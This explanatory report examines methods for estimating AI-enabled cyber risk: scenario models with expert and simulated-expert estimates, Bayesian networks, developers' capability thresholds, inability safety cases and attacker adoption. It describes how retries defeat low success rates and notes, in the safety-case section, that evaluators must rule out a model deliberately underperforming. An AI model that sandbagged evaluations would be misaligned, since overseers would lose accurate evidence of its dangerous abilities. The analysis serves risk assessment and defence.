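Murray and colleagues take the steps of an attack from MITRE ATT&CK, a public catalogue that sorts attackers' methods into 14 tactics. They treat every tactic they include as necessary, so they multiply the tactics' probabilities of success, each of which assumes that the previous tactic succeeded.

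Some tactics offer a choice of techniques. If an attacker has two techniques, each with an independent 40% chance of working, the tactic succeeds 64% of the time when the attacker can try both but only 40% when they have to pick one. The model has separate rules for steps that allow another try and steps that don't.

### Experts, simulated experts and simulation

Murray and colleagues approached 43 cybersecurity experts, and nine agreed to take part. They estimated only one scenario, ransomware against small companies. For each factor at each level of AI ability, the experts gave a best guess, the lowest and highest plausible values, and their confidence that the true value lay in that range. They then discussed their reasons at a workshop and revised their estimates.

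Each expert had to make 50 estimates for this scenario alone, one for each of ten factors at each of five levels of ability. For the other eight scenarios, the researchers had Claude Sonnet 4.5 play five imaginary experts with different backgrounds. A human expert checked the results for implausible values.

A Monte Carlo simulation then combined the estimates through many random draws. Each draw picked one expert, took a value for every factor from that expert's ranges and multiplied the values. The products form a range of possible annual damage, which can be very wide. If each of the four factors could be wrong by a factor of three in either direction, independently of the others, their product could be wrong by a factor of about nine.

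In the ransomware scenario, the simulated and human experts' probability estimates differed by 6% on average. The simulated estimates of quantities such as the number of attackers were up to 70% lower than the human ones. The human experts also predicted a much larger increase in total risk, in some cases by more than a factor of ten. The eight scenarios without human estimates may therefore understate the risk.

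In seven of the nine scenarios, the best AI of the time increased the expected damage. No single factor explained most of the increase across scenarios. The number of attacks per attacker was never the largest contributor, partly because the simulated experts thought more attacks would attract the police.

In the scenarios involving espionage and ransomware against large companies, AI appeared to reduce the damage. Murray and colleagues attribute this partly to the simulated experts, who expected AI tools to get in the way and often gave narrower ranges than in the estimates without AI. Cutting off the high end of a skewed range lowers its average, so some of the apparent reduction is probably an artefact. This result supports the researchers' advice against using their exact figures for decisions.

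Some problems would remain even with better experts. Attackers rarely publish their failures, and victims can report only the attacks they detect, so even the success rate of attacks without AI is uncertain. The model also leaves out how defenders would respond to AI.

### What happens to a benchmark score

The two benchmarks were Cybench and BountyBench, a set of 40 real flaws from bug-bounty programmes that a model has to detect, exploit or fix. Murray and colleagues ranked the tasks in each by difficulty. They then asked the experts to estimate the factors on the assumption that an AI could solve every task up to a certain point in the ranking. The model's level is the hardest task it can complete in a "single-sample test", meaning with one attempt.

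This discards much of what evaluators measure, including how often the model solves that task and what an attempt costs, so the experts have to guess how much an attacker would gain from retries. In the example of the criminal and the spy, a tenfold price cut would transform the criminal's business but leave the benchmark level unchanged.

The scale also has an upper limit. In late 2025, the best models were at the level of Claude Sonnet 4.5, which solved 55% of Cybench, and the highest level assumed an AI that could solve every task in the set. Models now score 100% in Anthropic's Cybench tests, so the highest level for factors that depend on Cybench roughly describes existing models. The method can't distinguish these models from more dangerous successors without harder tasks and a new round of expert estimates.

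### Updating an estimate with new evidence

*Toward Risk Thresholds for AI-Enabled Cyber Threats* (Jackson, Raman and colleagues, 2026) recommends using Bayesian networks to keep such estimates up to date. A Bayesian network is a diagram of uncertain quantities, with arrows showing which quantities influence others. Each quantity has a probability for every value it could take, given the values of the quantities that influence it. When new evidence changes one probability, the network recalculates the others.

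An assessor can enter an expert's opinion into the network as if it were a certain number of observations. Suppose an expert thinks that a model would get past some defence 10% of the time, and the assessor gives this opinion the weight of 20 attempts, two of them successful. A test of 30 attempts then yields nine successes. The combined estimate is 11 successes in 50 attempts, or 22%. With more test runs, the expert's opinion would gradually have less effect on the estimate.

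Murray and colleagues also use a Bayesian network, so the two approaches differ more in purpose than in mathematics. Murray and colleagues produce a figure in dollars per year for each scenario, whereas Jackson and colleagues want a network that gives the probability that a risk is, for example, "High" or "Intolerable". They also want assessors to be able to assume that a serious attack has happened and work backwards to the conditions that most probably led to it. Assessors can't answer all such questions with Murray and colleagues' simplified network, because it doesn't record how success at one tactic affects the chances of success at every other.

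Jackson and colleagues argue that Monte Carlo simulation typically needs established historical data, which is scarce for AI. But Murray and colleagues ran their simulation mostly on expert estimates, so an assessor can use both methods together. Both depend on the quality of those estimates.

Checking the network would be difficult because nobody has data on which risks turned out to be intolerable. Jackson and colleagues suggest one test, which is to give the network only what people knew before a real incident, such as the espionage campaign that used Claude, and see whether it predicts the incident.

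Even an accurate network wouldn't determine which risks are acceptable. Fifty break-ins at small companies and a 9.5% chance of one at a power company could have the same expected damage, yet people could reasonably disagree about which is worse. Jackson and colleagues describe this as a choice for society rather than a statistical question.

### What developers' thresholds leave to judgement

Developers currently use much simpler rules. A capability threshold in a safety framework describes an ability that would require more assessment or safeguards. The Frontier Model Forum's *Managing Advanced Cyber Risks in Frontier AI Frameworks* (2026) collects the cyber thresholds of six companies as of January 2026. The table shortens their wording and leaves out some lower levels and a threshold for fraud.

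| Threshold | What the model would do | What remains open |
|---|---|---|
| Amazon | Help a moderately skilled person find valuable new flaws and automate their exploitation | How much help is "material" |
| Anthropic | Enhance or automate sophisticated, destructive attacks | How large an improvement is "significant" |
| Google DeepMind | Help enough with high-impact attacks to add expected harm at severe scale | How much help is "sufficient" |
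| Meta | Break into a well-protected corporate network automatically, or find and reliably exploit critical unknown flaws | How often is "reliable" |
| Microsoft, High | Help people of low to medium skill carry out highly disruptive attacks | How much help is "meaningful" |
| OpenAI, High | Automate attacks on reasonably hardened targets, or the discovery and exploitation of useful flaws | How often the automation has to work |
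| OpenAI, Critical | Exploit unknown flaws in many hardened critical systems without human help, or attack hardened targets in new ways | How many systems, and how many attempts at each |

None of these thresholds includes a success rate or a number of attempts. Amazon and Microsoft refer to the skill of the person using the model, and Meta's framework also mentions flaws that human expert teams would need a month or more to find.

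Suppose the task of the model that succeeds in 5% of attempts were a complete attack on a reasonably hardened network. The model could automate such an attack, but only one time in twenty. OpenAI's High threshold is about removing bottlenecks to scaling attacks, so a 5% success rate could well be enough against many similar targets. It would be much less useful against one closely watched network. The threshold's wording leaves open whether such a model would meet it.

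Meta's word "reliable" could mean that the model usually succeeds in producing an exploit, or that an exploit, once produced, usually works. A model that needs 1,000 private attempts to write an exploit that then works every time would meet the threshold only under the second meaning. The threshold also requires the model to succeed before defenders can find and fix the flaw, which limits how many attempts it can make.

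Some developers have set numerical thresholds. According to Jackson and colleagues, the AI company Magic's threshold includes a tenfold cut in the cost of finding new flaws or breaking critical infrastructure, and OpenAI proposed a threshold of doubling an operator's productivity but later dropped it. Magic's threshold is also met if a talented computer science student who spends three months and $1 million on computing has a "substantial chance" of breaking critical infrastructure.

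Suppose "substantial" means 50% and each attempt costs $40. The student can afford 25,000 attempts. If failures have no consequences, a success rate of about 0.003% per attempt is enough. If each failure has a 50% chance of ending the campaign, the required rate is 33%, roughly 12,000 times higher. Anyone setting a threshold therefore needs to specify what happens after a failure, even if the threshold already includes a budget and a deadline.

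The baseline can also move. Jackson and colleagues object that many frameworks compare a new model with existing AI instead of with attackers who have no AI. If each of five successive models helps attackers 20% more than the one before, no single increase looks dramatic, but the fifth model helps them about 2.5 times as much as the starting point.

The Frontier Model Forum acknowledges that developers have to judge what "significant" help means, and that there is little agreement on what counts as good security in a target. It recommends basing decisions on several kinds of evidence, though it remains unclear which combination is enough. This flexibility has some value, because a fixed score on one benchmark would soon be out of date. But it also means that two careful developers could get the same test results for the same model and reach different decisions.

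These decisions have large consequences. Under its *Preparedness Framework*, OpenAI doesn't release a model that reaches High until it has sufficiently reduced the risks, and a model that reaches Critical needs safeguards even during development. In December 2025, OpenAI was planning as if each new model could reach High, according to Axios' *New OpenAI models likely pose "high" cybersecurity risk, company says* (2025). Its models' score on a capture-the-flag test had risen from 27% to 76% in about three months.

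On 7 August 2026, OpenAI's *Responding to the next frontier of critical cyber capabilities* (2026) announced that, based on internal tests and expert assessments, the company could not rule out Critical abilities in its upcoming model Astra. Eleven days later, OpenAI's *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (2026) cited preliminary evidence that Astra might meet the threshold. OpenAI therefore acted before it had proof, which is sensible if a mistake could be very harmful. According to eWeek's *OpenAI Overhauls AI Safety Controls as Models Reach ‘Critical’ Cyber Threshold* (2026), OpenAI was also rewriting its safety rules, so the wording in the table may change.

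### Showing that a model can't do something

A developer that acts whenever it can't rule out an ability needs to know what would rule it out. *Safety case template for frontier AI* (Goemans, Buhl and colleagues, 2024) sets out a safety case for this purpose. A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system's risk is acceptable. This one is an inability argument, meaning an argument that a model couldn't cause unacceptable harm even without safeguards.

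The developer first lists the ways attackers could use the model, starting with the easiest. One example is helping a technical person without security training find and exploit flaws in critical infrastructure. The developer then selects capture-the-flag tasks that represent this work and measures how people of different skill levels perform on them. If the novice with the model, or the model acting as an agent, scores no better than a "Cybersecurity Apprentice" with one to three years' experience, the developer concludes that the model can't raise the novice to that level. The developer must also show that the testers made a serious effort to bring out the model's abilities and that the model didn't deliberately underperform.

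The template doesn't specify a success rate or a number of attempts. Suppose apprentices succeed at a task 30% of the time and the model succeeds 25% of the time. The model counts as unable to match an apprentice, but an attacker who can use it to try the task 25 times is almost certain to succeed.

Goemans and colleagues do give each type of attacker a budget, which an assessor could use to fill the gap. Their technical novice can spend up to $1,000 over several weeks, enough for 25 attempts at $40 each. If the assessor will accept at most a 10% chance that this attacker succeeds even once, the success rate per attempt has to be below about 0.42%. Showing this with 95% confidence takes about 710 attempts without a success and costs about $28,400.

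Cheaper attempts don't reduce that cost. At $4 each, the attacker can afford 250 attempts, so the evaluator needs about 7,100 failures, which again cost about $28,400. Under this standard, the number of failed tests needed for each attempt the attacker can make is:

ln(0.05) / ln(0.9) ≈ 28.4

If the evaluator and the attacker pay the same price per attempt, the evaluator has to spend about 28 times the attacker's budget on each task. For an attacker with a single attempt, 29 failures are enough. But Goemans and colleagues assume that a moderately resourced state spends $1 million to $10 million on an operation. If the state could spend all of that on private retries, the evaluator would need $28 million to $284 million for one task.

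Failed attempts alone can't show that a model would be unable to help a well-funded attacker who can retry freely. The evaluator would also need to explain the failures, for example by showing that the model lacks a necessary skill and that neither tools nor human advice can supply it. Even thousands of failures wouldn't show that the model is incapable if the same fault in the test caused them all.

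Testing the easiest scenario first is reasonable only if "easiest" accounts for retries. A model might fail at a simple intrusion that allows one attempt but succeed at a harder offline research task that allows a thousand. A developer who tested only the intrusion would wrongly conclude that the model could not do the research.

Goemans and colleagues recognise that their claims are too absolute, because the template treats each one as either true or false. If the argument depends on five independent claims and the developer is 90% sure of each, the chance that all five are true is only 59%. They suggest attaching probabilities to the claims in future work, but they chose a qualitative standard for the overall risk because they thought nobody could yet evaluate a numerical one reliably. Murray and colleagues attached a warning to their own figures a year later, which suggests that this caution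 was justified.

### Whether attackers would use the model

A model may be able to help with an attack that few people want to carry out. *LLM Cyber Evaluations Don't Capture Real-World Risk* (Lukošiūtė and Swanda, 2025) argues that evaluators often treat success on a task as evidence of risk without asking whether attackers would adopt the model or how much damage they would do with it. The paper suggests that attackers are more likely to adopt a tool if it saves money, lets them attack more targets, requires little expertise or helps them get past defences. The damage depends on who adopts it and whether it makes new kinds of attack possible.

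Lukošiūtė and Swanda's main example is phishing. Language models could write convincing emails by 2023, yet the FBI recorded no notable increase in reported phishing that year. An industry group counted far fewer attacks after a provider of free web addresses shut down. Lukošiūtė and Swanda infer that writing the emails was probably not what limited attackers.

Lukošiūtė and Swanda also wrote 100 requests that an attacker might put to a chatbot and tested three models from 2023 and 2024. The models complied with at least 90% of the requests and answered between 33% and 55% correctly. Lukošiūtė and Swanda still judged the risk only moderate, because the models mostly helped people who already had some skill use known methods faster.

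That judgement was about chatbots and is out of date for agents. In the espionage and FortiGate campaigns, attackers adopted AI for real operations. But the argument about adoption and damage doesn't depend on the models of 2024. The paper also accepts that nobody can reliably predict which abilities will become threats, so testing a wide range can still provide early warning.

A scenario model can address much of the objection. Murray, Swanda and colleagues use a formula with separate factors for the number of attackers, the number of attacks and the damage. But the human experts disagreed most about these quantities, so including them makes the uncertainty visible without reducing it.

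The formula also only partly accounts for adoption, because the estimates with AI assume that every attacker in the scenario makes full use of it. In the earlier example, AI raised the expected damage sixfold. If only 30% of the attackers used it and the rest did not, the increase would be about 2.5-fold. An assessor could add the share of attackers who use AI as a fifth factor and update it as new incidents become known.

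That share can change suddenly when prices fall. Suppose the criminal with 1,000 possible targets earns $500 from each success. If each success costs $800, a rational criminal wouldn't use the model because it would lose money. After the tenfold price cut, each success costs $80 and makes a profit of $420. Many criminals now have a reason to use the model, even though its success rate is still 5%.
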